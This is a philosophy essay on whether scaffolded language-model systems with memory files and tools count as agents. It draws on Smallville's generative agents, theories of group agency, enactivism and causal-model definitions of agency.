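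Fodor's requirement about everyday psychology is the hardest for the characters to meet. When asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, a character called Tom wasn't sure there was one, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with her there. The software had retrieved the memory of his plan without the memory of the invitation. Four other characters said they were interested in the party but had made no plan to go. People have similar lapses, and Fodor asks only that the generalisations be largely true, so a few such cases don't refute the claim, though frequent ones would.

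Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to behave, and in some versions also to think, in certain ways. Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other, so one has to assess the whole pattern of behaviour. The users gave Isabella the intention of holding a party, and she invited guests, gathered materials and persuaded Maria to help her decorate the café.

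Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that interpretationists such as Dennett should agree, because little besides the goal of holding a party connects her many conversations. They exaggerate when they write that she met every resident of the village. Park and colleagues report that twelve of the other 24 characters heard about the party and that five came. The argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because a host whose invitation reaches half the village plainly wants a party.

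Functionalists disagree about which roles make a state a belief. Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine, defined by how they relate to inputs, outputs and one another. On this view, software could have mental states. David Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology and identifying beliefs and desires with whatever states make those platitudes true. Lewis's version almost directly supports the conclusion that language agents have beliefs and desires, because their designers arranged the files to work in the way the platitudes describe. Labelling a file "beliefs" is irrelevant on Lewis's theory, and the sentences in the file would not be beliefs if the software never consulted it.

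Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by their roles in scientific psychology, may still decline to attribute beliefs to such a system, since human beliefs could turn out to depend on ways of storing and combining information that a file with a search score lacks. Critics often call this view chauvinistic because it could also deny beliefs to intelligent aliens with unfamiliar brains. The objection has some force here, since List and Pettit count a robot that sets fallen bottles upright as an agent, and its inner workings resemble ours even less than this system's do.

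Other theories do require consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an unconscious system with the other dispositions would be a borderline believer. On a hedonic theory of desire, a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. A defender of the three conditions can set these theories aside, because the conditions require only that states play the right roles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that a language model outside such an architecture has desires stable enough to make it an agent. If they are right, the files help create the desires as well as record them.

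### A history of its own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a higher standard. They hold that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what that individual has learned and done), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings) and its environment. The agent's actions change all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may go on to try the stone on other objects.

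They deny that language models meet this standard, even with tools attached. Designers prepare such a system for a kind of task and prescribe what it should learn, so its behaviour depends more on the kind of system it is than on its individual history. One of their examples is Coscientist, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory devices. Asked to perform a particular chemical reaction, it looked up the conditions, calculated the quantities and ran the experiment. But it had a fixed set of tools and returned to its initial state after each experiment, so nothing it had done could influence the next one.

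The Smallville characters have the opposite strengths. Each character's memories and plans come from its own experiences, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow that the characters may be genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues themselves make no such claim, and compare the characters to animated Disney figures. But the simulation is a closed world, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that the memory would work as well in an open one. They suggest combining Smallville's memory with tools like Coscientist's, and letting the system adapt its tools or write new ones.

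The system that repairs the library's program would probably fail this test. Its notes give it a history, but it can't add to its three tools, and the goal it forms for itself, a leap-year rule, is only a step towards the goal it was given. The table robot would fail too, because it has no history to draw on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore want a system's behaviour to come from its own past, which List and Pettit's definition doesn't require. Their objection doesn't show that current systems fail the definition's three conditions.

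By 2026, some commercial systems had much of the combination they describe. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs its Claude models for other developers. The service keeps a log of everything that happens in a session, separate from both the model's context window and the scaffold. Every tool takes a name and an input and returns text. The model can also write code and run it in a sealed-off environment, so it can make new tools. If the scaffold crashes, a fresh copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The model can retrieve chosen stretches of the log, and a memory tool lets it write files that last from one session to the next. An earlier design, in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, used something very like the library system's notes. The model updated a progress file in each session, so it could start the next one with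 an empty context and quickly see from the file where the work stood.

In May 2026, Anthropic added a process it calls dreaming, which resembles reflection in Smallville. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming runs on a schedule, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and revises what the system remembers. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or check the changes first. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that it can go through up to 100 past sessions and removes duplicate and outdated entries, but leaves the original memory intact. A system with this feature has an accessible history in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense, and code gives it a repertoire that can grow. It is less clear whether the system forms new goals of its own, because developers still set most of its tasks.

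### Does the model do all the work?

A sceptic will say that a sentence in a file is only a record, like a diary entry, and nobody thinks a diary believes anything. On this view, the note about line 14 is a string of characters until the model reads it, so any belief must be in the model. The rest of the system would only fetch text for the model, without understanding it.

Experience with real scaffolds lends this some support. An engineer at Anthropic had separate copies of Claude Opus 4.5 plan, code and test a program for making video games. Working alone, the model had produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, but cost more than twenty times as much to produce. The engineer then removed parts of the system one at a time and switched to a newer model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the scaffold to divide the work into stages, and the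 separate tester helped only on the hardest parts. Without the planner, though, it built a program with fewer features. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had tended to finish too early as its context filled up, so designers made the scaffold clear the context regularly. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so the clearing became unnecessary.

These are one person's observations of a few projects, but they suggest that better models take over work that scaffolds used to do. The parts that became unnecessary were aids to planning and checking, but the simplified system still had its tools, its loop and a process that summarised earlier work when the context grew too long. An improved model might immediately identify that the library's program needs a leap-year rule, but it would still need something else to save the file.

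The comparison with the diary also asks too much of a belief. A memory stored in a person's brain does nothing either until other processes retrieve and use it, and no one expects the stored trace to understand itself. On a functionalist account, the belief is a state of the whole arrangement, in which a sentence is stored, the scaffold retrieves it when it matters, and the model uses it to decide what to do. (One could instead place the file in the agent's surroundings, like a calendar on a wall, but that is a question about where the agent ends.)

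Smallville gives a further reason to doubt that the model does everything. All 25 characters depend on the same model with the same weights, so the model alone can't explain why Isabella organises a party while Klaus works on his research. They act differently because their memory streams differ. A sceptic can reply that a cook makes different dishes from different recipes, and nobody thinks that a recipe is a belief. But the library system revises its notes when a test fails and relies on the revised version later, whereas a recipe doesn't change when a dish goes wrong. A file that nothing updated, or that the software seldom retrieved when it was needed, would indeed be a mere record. One Smallville character had heard that Sam was running for mayor but answered a question about the election as though he hadn't, so the stored sentence wasn't working as a belief at that moment.

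Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work allows a stronger version of the sceptic's argument. They suggest that a puppet, however complicated its behaviour, has no beliefs because every explanation of its movements involves the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. They use the same test to deny beliefs to characters in a novel, whose author works out what each would do, and to Microsoft, whose lawyers file a lawsuit while thinking about what Microsoft is doing. Smallville's software works rather like the novelist. It gives the model a summary of a character's traits and memories and prompts it for how that character should react. If the model has thoughts about the character's behaviour, the test seems to imply that the character has no beliefs either.

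They could answer that the model is part of the character, since they liken it to the character's cerebral cortex. But lawyers are part of Microsoft in a similar way, so this answer might imply that the company has beliefs after all. A safer answer is that a lawyer has beliefs and desires of his own, whereas a model by itself may not, although the evidence that models have representational states weakens this answer. The library system is less exposed to the objection because its model mostly represents line 14 and the test results, and the scaffold never prompts it to imagine what a character would do.

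## Can a whole be an agent when none of its parts is?

A company consists of people, who are already agents. The system that repaired the library's program consists of a language model, some ordinary code, three tools and a file of notes. The code and the file are clearly not agents, and the model on its own doesn't meet the condition on action. So the system's similarity to a company in how it is organised isn't enough to show that it is an agent. An opponent can answer that a company is an agent only because its staff are, and that none of the system's parts is an agent.

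The objection would be weaker if the bare model were an agent, as Dai's mapping implies. The composite system would then resemble a firm with one employee and a lot of machinery. But many people deny that the model is an agent, so the case that composite systems are agents is stronger if it doesn't depend on the model being one.

### Does the theory of groups need members who are agents?

List and Pettit's three conditions for agency don't refer to members, so a composite system could meet them even if none of its parts is an agent. But it would need a different explanation of how it meets them. List and Pettit's explanation for companies starts from the members' own judgments and preferences, which an aggregation procedure such as a vote turns into those of the group. List adds that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act.

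The philosopher Peter French put more weight on organisation. He argued in 1979 that a company has a "corporate internal decision structure", which, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, consists of an organisational chart and decision-making rules. The structure combines individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision, so we can redescribe what they did as something the company intended. Suppose a chain of bookshops may open a branch only if its finance director recommends it and the board votes in favour. One board member votes yes because he expects higher sales, and another because she would like a bookshop near her home. If the board adopts a report that recommends the branch because it would increase sales, the company has decided to open it to sell more books, whatever each member privately wanted.

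A composite system has something like both halves of this structure. The scaffold determines when the model runs and what it receives, much as a chart determines who reports to whom. It also has rules about which outputs count as instructions to a tool. Critics of French object that companies often don't make decisions in the way their charts describe. This objection applies less to the software, because the computer actually runs the scaffold's code. But French's structure combines people's intentions, and the parts of a composite system may have no intentions to combine.

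The rules of the bookshop chain would count a board member's vote even if she had tossed a coin. List makes a related point about responsibility. Members may contribute to a group's action merely as causes or as parts of its structure, sometimes unwittingly, so the action isn't automatically also theirs. A group therefore doesn't need every member to exercise agency over everything it does. But if the whole board tossed coins, its decisions would no longer depend on the finance director's report, and nobody would have reason to say that the company wanted higher sales. The members make the company responsive to information, so a system without people has to get that responsiveness from somewhere else.

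*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes group agency as ranging from ant colonies to corporate boards. If that is right, the members of a group agent don't have to be persons. They may still have to be agents, because an ant that finds food and carries it home plausibly meets the three conditions by itself.

Manuel Velasquez rejects French's view of companies. According to Fourie, he argues that actions always originate in a company's members, and that the company only carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later added that people have "intrinsic" intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind, whereas we can only speak of a company as if it had intentionality. If he is right, a composite system isn't an agent either, since the only intrinsic intentions involved belong to the people who build and use it. But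 this objection applies equally to companies. It also relies on consciousness, which List's conditions leave out, so someone who accepts the theory of group agency has already rejected it.

### Constituting a system and causing it

List distinguishes the two cases because people constitute group agents but usually only cause AI systems to exist and run. He compares the designers of an AI system to parents, who do much to shape their child but are not part of her. When she grows up, she is an agent distinct from them. A company's view may change if the members of its board all change their minds, but if the library's programmer changes her mind about leap years after starting the repair system, nothing in the system changes unless she tells it.

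List uses this difference to answer a worry about reduction, namely that a group's agency is nothing more than its members' agency, because the group's attitudes supervene on theirs. List and Pettit reply with mathematical results showing that a rational group can't generally form its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone. List has no such results for AI systems, but he thinks he doesn't need them. An AI system's attitudes don't supervene on any human's, so the worry doesn't arise in the same form.

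The challenge does arise in another form for composite systems, because they too have constituents. Given the same weights, code, notes and input, such a system can behave differently only by chance. A critic of group agency wants to replace one agent, the company, with many, whereas a critic of composite agency wants to explain the system's behaviour without mentioning any agents. Neuroscience poses the same challenge to human agency.

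### Neurons are not agents either

No neuron believes that there is tea in the kitchen, but the person it is part of may believe this and go to make some. A functionalist can use this to answer the objection that a whole cannot be an agent unless its parts are. If every agent needed parts that were agents, those parts would need them too, and so on down to molecules. Either molecules are agents, or nothing is, or some agents have parts that are not agents. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simpler agents, but these have parts as well, so the same question arises for them. For List and Pettit, the robot that sets bottles upright is an even plainer case of an agent whose parts are not agents, because nobody would call its wheels or receptors agents.

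This reply refutes the principle that agents need agents as parts, but it doesn't show that connecting a model, a script and a file makes an agent. Most collections of non-agents, such as a dish of unconnected neurons, are not agents. The reasons for thinking that the library system is an agent have to come from how its parts work together, such as how it alternates between two mistakes when it loses its notes.

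Some philosophers accept the reply's point about neurons but reject its extension to software. Enactivists base agency on the biological organisation of living things, and Fourie gives the three conditions in their most widely used definition. The system must set its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than have an observer draw it. It must have norms that come from what it needs to continue existing. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment, so that the two don't simply influence each other equally. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to current language models and conclude that the models are not agents.

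The library system would also do badly by enactivist standards. The programmer decides which files belong to it, and it won't cease to exist if the tests fail. A company might do slightly better, since it can go bankrupt. But enactivists don't require an agent's parts to be agents. They would say that a living cell regulates itself, even though it consists entirely of molecules. They disagree with functionalists about which kinds of organisation produce an agent, and the table robot fails the enactivist conditions as clearly as the library system does.

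The comparison with neurons has another weakness. Connections between neurons change with experience, and employees learn, but a script changes only when a programmer edits it, and the model's weights are fixed after training. Perhaps the parts of an agent needn't be agents but must be able to adapt. Recent mathematical work on agency lets us state this suggestion precisely.

### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

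Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If someone instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left once it has had enough trials to discover the change.

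*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It begins with a causal game, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The variables are decisions, chance events and utilities (measures of how well things have gone for someone). The mouse's decision influences its position, which together with the cheese's location determines the mouse's utility.

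Each variable also has a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on whatever influences it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its decision is its policy. The settings of all the other mechanisms form the context in which the mouse has to choose a policy. A policy s is a best response to a context c if no other available policy has a higher expected utility:

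s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[ U | s′, c ]

Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism an agent, relative to a utility, if it responds rationally to that utility in every context. They mostly take responding rationally to mean giving a best response, though the definition allows other standards.

This definition alone would make everything an agent. Even the rock responds perfectly to a utility that is the same whatever happens, because every response is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts when given the same immediate inputs. The mouse, unlike the rock, qualifies because it goes right in one context and left in another.

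### When one model can replace another

A group may be a single agent in this sense if a simpler model, with one variable for the group's decision, correctly predicts what the group does. Suppose a detailed model of a chain of bookshops contains every manager and every shop, while a simple one contains only "the chain", which sets an average price. To compare the models, one might introduce a new tax. One could put the tax into the detailed model, work out what every shop charges and then take the average. Or one could translate the tax into the terms of the simple model and read off the price directly. The simple model is a faithful abstraction if the two methods always give the same result, or the same probabilities where chance plays a part:

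P( τ(V) | y ) = P( V* | ω(y) )

Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. τ translates values from the detailed model to the simple one, and ω does the same for y, a change to some of the detailed model's mechanisms. Each variable in the simple model corresponds to its own set of one or more variables in the detailed model, but the simple model may leave some detailed variables out. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

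Agents with the same goal don't necessarily form a further agent by this test. Suppose two programmers each choose between an old and a new file format. They both get 2 points if both choose the new one, 1 point if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. If each takes the other's choice as given, they may both stay with the old format, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format, so a model with one agent makes a wrong prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the result changes if each programmer instead assumes that the other will adapt to whatever he chooses. Both then choose the new format, and one can faithfully model them as a single agent. The members and their goal are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how they make their choices. (The paper also uses the framework to measure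 how closely countries with different voting systems behave like single agents.)

### An actor and a critic

Their main example of a whole with a goal of its own is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each choice will bring, and the actor tries to make the choice with the highest prediction. Neither part has the true reward as its own utility.

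Suppose the actor can pull a left or a right lever. A lamp comes on with probability 0.2 after the left lever and 0.7 after the right. The program then receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. For the left lever, the critic should predict 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. For the right, it should predict 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The actor compares these numbers and pulls the right lever. If the reward instead comes mostly when the lamp is off, an accurate critic changes its predictions and the actor changes levers.

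| Situation | Critic's predictions (left, right) | True chance of reward (left, right) | Actor pulls | A reward-maximiser would pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mostly when the lamp is on | 0.26, 0.66 | 0.26, 0.66 | Right | Right |
| Reward mostly when the lamp is off | 0.74, 0.34 | 0.74, 0.34 | Left | Left |
| Lamp off rewarded, but critic's old predictions held fixed | 0.26, 0.66 | 0.74, 0.34 | Right | Left |

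The last row shows that the actor isn't pursuing the reward itself, since it keeps pulling the worse lever as long as the critic recommends it. The critic isn't pursuing the reward either, because it does equally well by correctly predicting a low one. But when both parts work normally, they jointly behave exactly like a single agent maximising the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested modelling the pair as one agent without saying why this was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model.

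The single-agent model also reveals an unwanted incentive that someone checking the program one part at a time would miss. A standard test for incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, implies that neither has an incentive to influence the lamp. The pair does have one, because the lamp affects the reward. However, the single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what happens in the last row of the table, where someone has interfered with the critic.

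Kenton and colleagues describe actors and learners in such programs as "non-agentic components". In the formal model, however, each part maximizes its own utility as far as it can and changes its policy when the context changes, so both are non-trivial agents. The example therefore shows that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, but not that it can be an agent when none of its parts is.

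### What fixed parts rule out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that limits how agency can emerge. It concerns a strong abstraction and any one variable in the simple model, such as the group's decision. It makes two further assumptions:

- When one translates the inputs to that variable from the detailed model to the simple one, different values always remain different.
- Each corresponding mechanism in the detailed model has a single fixed setting, whatever the settings of all the other mechanisms.

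If both assumptions hold, the variable's mechanism is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some change to the detailed model. The relevant parts are fixed, so they respond to their inputs in the same way in both contexts. The translation keeps different inputs distinct, so the group's decision also depends on its inputs in the same way in both. A non-trivial agent would have to respond to its inputs differently in at least two contexts, so the group is not a non-trivial agent.

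The assumption about inputs rules out cases where a part only seems to adapt because the model records too little about its input. For example, a valve might open when a lamp is red and stay shut when it is green, while a simple model records only whether the lamp is lit. In that model, the valve seems to respond to light in a building with red lamps and to ignore it in a building with green ones, as though it had adapted to the building, even though it follows the same rule in both. The proof also seems to need an unstated assumption that the simple model includes everything that feeds into the fixed parts. Otherwise, an omitted part that adapted could change the decision through them.

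The proposition is about parts that never adapt, which isn't quite the same as parts that are not agents. A mattress that sags where its owner sleeps has adapted, because it responds differently to weight from then on, but it has no goal. Taken literally, the definition makes the mattress a non-trivial agent, since any change counts as a best response to a constant utility. Only things that never adapt are then non-agents, and the proposition comes close to implying that non-agents can't form an agent, but this is a weak conclusion when so few things are non-agents. If we instead require an agent's utility to depend on what happens, the mattress is not an agent, and the proposition leaves open whether parts that adapt without a goal can form one.

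### Does the proposition count against composite systems?

The weights and the scaffold's code don't change while the library system is working, so the proposition might seem to apply to it. Suppose the system repairs a different program every night and keeps its notes. One day the editing tool starts counting lines from 0 instead of 1, so each edit lands one line too low. The first night, the system detects that it has changed the wrong line and makes a note of it. From then on, it asks for line 13 in order to change line 14.

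Whether the proposition applies depends on how one models the notes. If they are an input, every mechanism is fixed, because the model and the scaffold handle any given notes and test results just as they did before the tool changed. The proposition then applies, and the system is at most a trivial agent. If the notes are part of the system's policy, the change in the tool changed that policy. The assumption of fixed parts is then false, and the system resembles the mouse that has learned where the cheese is.

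*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' method for this kind of dependence. The method finds an agent in a model that includes mechanism variables but none in a version without them, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The paper instead proposes using ordinary causal models and measuring goal-directedness by degree, rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents.

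The choice matters just as much for people. One could model a woman's brain by treating the current strength of every neural connection as an input and the laws of physiology as fixed mechanisms. What she had learned would then be another input, and by the same reasoning she would not be a non-trivial agent. Nobody would conclude from this that people are not agents. It would be more natural to count what she has learned as part of how she decides, and to count the library system's notes that way too if they work in the same way. So the proposition gives no reason to deny agency to composite systems in particular, though it does rule out non-trivial agency for a system that keeps nothing between tasks and whose every input appears in the model.

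The proposition is relevant to List and Pettit's theory even though Jørgensen and colleagues define agency by behaviour. They ask whether treating a group as an agent predicts what it does, and say that there may be more to agency than this. List accepts successful interpretation as evidence of agency, and predicting how a system would respond to changes is stronger evidence than describing what it has already done. A realist can therefore treat a positive result from Jørgensen and colleagues' framework as evidence of agency.

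A negative result means less to a realist, because Kenton and colleagues' definition differs from List and Pettit's on simple cases. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater that has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by their definition. The table robot would presumably fail in the same way if its levers began to knock bottles over, yet List and Pettit count it as an agent.

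Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change to the heater. They say the same of a program trained by rewards, which usually won't adapt after training, although training in a different environment would have produced a different program. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. For the library system, that process includes the model's training and the work of the people who wrote the scaffold.

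## Are the system's goals its own?

While the library system repaired the program, the programmer's instruction served as a goal on every turn. An opponent can accept this and still deny that the system wanted anything, because the programmer wanted the twelve tests to pass and the model's developers had trained it to do what users ask. On this view, a composite system only nominally meets List and Pettit's condition on motivational states, because its goals belong to other people.

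Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of a program that monitors a user's mental health. The program learns to recognise warning signs that its designers didn't list, and responds by suggesting a helpline. If the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that to explain why it errs in this direction, we need to know both how the software works and that its designers wanted vulnerable people to seek help. The program may set itself further goals as it runs, but she regards these as subgoals that serve the designers' purposes. She would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, because their offspring would exist to meet the needs of a research project, perhaps one in which breeding cost less than building each generation.

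Popa allows AI systems a kind of agency, but argues that they can't be morally responsible because their goals come from humans. Anyone who denies them agency for the same reason still needs to explain why a goal that people supplied can't also be a goal of the system that pursues it.

### Goals that someone else supplied

Companies also get their goals from other people. Suppose the founders of a housing charity wrote in its charter that it exists to provide cheap homes. A century later the founders are dead, and some of the staff work there only for the salary. The charity still buys land, borrows money and sues negligent builders to provide cheap homes. If a goal that came from outside couldn't be a system's own, this goal wouldn't be the charity's, and it is hard to see whose it would be.

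People don't invent most of their goals. A woman may want to be a doctor because her parents praised doctors throughout her childhood, but the wish is still hers. Likewise, an AI system's goals may be its own even if its designers gave it those goals.

The library system has less control over its goals than the woman or the charity has. The woman can weigh medicine against other careers and change her mind, and the charity's trustees can usually amend the charter, whereas the system never considers whether the program is worth repairing. The programmer also gives it a new instruction for every task, which parents rarely do with grown children. But List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't require control over goals. Their robot meets it even though it can't decide to leave the bottles lying down, just as a smoker can have a craving for a cigarette that he can't get rid of.

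A goal's outside origin doesn't by itself show that the goal isn't the agent's own, because any agent's goals trace back to some that it didn't choose. An opponent might object that an employee follows instructions for reasons of her own, such as earning a wage, while the library system's nearest equivalent is a tendency to help users, which its developers also put there. But the employee needs the wage for food and shelter, and she didn't choose to need those.

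### Intentions only "as if"

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what an organisation does, and that the organisation has only "as if" intentions. This case against corporate agency doesn't depend on who wrote the charter. As Fourie explains, Velasquez thinks we sometimes attribute "as if" intentions descriptively, by analogy with human intentions, and sometimes prescriptively, by declaring that everyone must treat the organisation as though it had real intentions, which is common in law. "The system wants all twelve tests to pass" would be a descriptive attribution. A court ruling that a trading program must count as intending the orders it places would be a prescriptive one.

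A functionalist can agree about prescriptive attributions. Courts in some countries let people sue a ship, and nobody thinks this gives the ship desires. But some descriptive analogies fit much more closely than others. When a dam blocks a river that we say "wants" to reach the sea, the water collects, and nothing in the river registers where the sea is or looks for another way there. When the library system's first edit made a different test fail, the system recorded the failure and tried another edit. For a functionalist, a state that works this way is a desire, so there is no need to say that the system only acts "as if" it had one.

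List and Pettit give a similar answer for groups, whose agency they regard as real. They can accept that individuals cause everything a company does. The board member who voted for a new bookshop because it would be near her home helped cause the company's decision, but she didn't share its purpose, which was to increase sales.

The library system has no members whose intentions could explain what it does. The programmer's intentions explain why it worked on the program, but she never intended the mistaken change from 28 to 29. Velasquez could say that nobody intended it, just as nobody intends a smoke alarm to go off when toast burns, because he thinks real intentions exist only in conscious minds and the system doesn't have one. By that reasoning, an unconscious system that had invented all its own goals would have no real intentions either, while a conscious robot could sincerely want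 something its designers had chosen. So his argument is more about consciousness than about borrowed goals.

A related distinction does depend on borrowing. Philosophers call a sign's meaning "derived" when it comes from people's use of the sign, as with the word "exit" over a door. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) suggests that language models have derived intentionality at a further remove. The texts they learn from already derived their meaning from human writers, and the models then produce texts of their own, such as written chains of reasoning, which guide their later outputs. The library system's note about leap years would be one such text. A functionalist can accept this history but deny that it settles anything, because the note affects the next edit in the same way wherever its meaning came from.

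### Purposes that matter to an agent

Dai objects more directly that an AI system's goals are borrowed. Her volitional view draws on Charles Taylor's distinction between original and derivative purposes. A computer calculates a payroll only because its designers and users have that purpose. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate digits of pi, Taylor writes, the machine would be doing that instead. People and animals have original purposes because things matter to them. Dai argues that more capable AI systems still have only derivative purposes, because how well a system pursues a purpose does not determine whose purpose it is.

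Taylor's example suits the payroll computer better than List and Pettit's robot. One owner may want bottles upright for tidiness and another for an experiment, but in both cases the robot looks for fallen bottles and stops when they are all standing. This behavior doesn't depend on how anyone interprets its movements. The library system likewise keeps going until all the tests pass, whether the programmer cares about the library's fines or is only trying out the software. Both machines have goals that don't vary with the user's reasons, though perhaps nothing matters to them.

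Taylor also thinks that human agents do more than pursue purposes. They compare their motives by asking which ones fit the kind of person they hope to be, which he calls strong evaluation. Someone might refuse to run away, for example, because she wants to be courageous. Taylor holds that animals are capable only of weak evaluation, in which an agent compares options by their outcomes, yet he credits them with original purposes. A system could therefore have goals of its own without being a strong evaluator.

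Dai considers whether training could provide something like strong evaluation. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, then learns from the revisions. One could describe this as asking which version of the model would be morally better. Dai answers that people wrote the principles, so any purpose the model gets from them is derivative. This argument is insufficient, because a believer who tries to live by scripture didn't write it either. If the believer differs from the model, the difference is that she cares about living up to what she reads. Dai doubts that a model has anything comparable, since its weights represent the world without including any regard for itself. But Dai admits that no observation could confirm or rule out original purpose, so the concept is of little help in identifying which systems have it.

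### Goals that come from staying alive

Enactivists say more precisely what it takes for something to matter to a system. Barandiaran and Almendros name the three enactivist conditions and illustrate them with a bacterium:

- Individuality: the bacterium's metabolism makes its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- Normativity: sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad because of what it needs in order to continue, whatever an observer thinks.
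- Interactional asymmetry: the bacterium itself is the source of its movement towards sugar, whereas a hospital patient in the care of a nurse may benefit from being moved but isn't acting.

They argue that ChatGPT depends on people to keep it running and loses nothing if it fails. Its training adjusted it to reduce errors that people had defined. They take the way a model carries on after a mistake as a sign that it lacks norms, even though it can often identify the mistake when asked. They also find it hard to say what the system is, since it could be the text, the network or the hardware.

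Barandiaran and Almendros also discuss models with added memory, planning, self-evaluation and tools. They compare a model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and writes himself notes and instructions to regain the agency he has lost. With these additions, a model can produce text that later guides it, so it no longer merely reacts to a user's prompt. They accept that this moves it towards interactional asymmetry, but they deny that it is a genuine agent because it still doesn't sustain itself or generate its own norms.

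The comparison with Leonard helps both sides. If notes can restore his agency, then information in a file can serve as memory, as the case for composite systems assumes. But Leonard already has desires and uses the notes to act on them, so his example doesn't show that a file can replace a missing motive.

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that on a functionalist view it is "difficult to rule out" that systems like ChatGPT are agents. They disagree with functionalists mainly about normativity. Like them, Popa relies on the account of minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. She quotes a version in which a distinguishable system does something by itself according to a goal or norm, and she lets people supply the norm. The library system passes if people may supply the norm, but fails if it has to generate the norm by keeping itself in existence.

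The obvious objection is that people often pursue goals that endanger them. A hunger striker's goal hardly comes from what her body needs. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer this because they don't limit self-maintenance to the body. They think a person is also a network of habits that maintains itself through her actions, and that her projects help preserve this identity. Their example is a philosopher who strives to write well because he identifies as a philosopher.

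This answer makes it less obvious that software could never qualify. Imagine a system that has repaired a library's programs for years, following its notes on how to write good code and adding to them after each repair. An enactivist would say that nothing is at risk, because the notes stay on the disk even if the system never repairs anything again, whereas habits fade without use. So suppose the scaffold also deletes any note the system hasn't used for a month, so that the pattern survives only through the system's activity. A functionalist would find it strange if a rule for deleting files had turned the system into an agent, since the system repairs programs exactly as before. An enactivist would probably agree that it hadn't, because the programmer wrote the rule, while a bacterium continually rebuilds the processes that keep it alive.

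Velasquez and the enactivists can't both be right about goals. A bacterium presumably has no conscious mind, so by Velasquez's standard it has no real purposes, but for Barandiaran and Almendros it is a clear example of an agent. An opponent of composite agency has to choose between these arguments, and both create difficulties. Requiring consciousness would exclude companies, while requiring self-production would make it doubtful that a charity with a safe endowment has goals of its own.

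### How could one tell whose goal it is?

For a functionalist, whether a goal is a system's own must depend on what keeps the system working towards it. Popa notes that nobody would attribute agency to a remote-controlled robot, even if it carried out some sequences of operations by itself. The goal is the operator's, and the robot stops pursuing it when the operator puts down the controls. The library's programmer, by contrast, could start the repair and then forget about it, and the system would still fix line 14.

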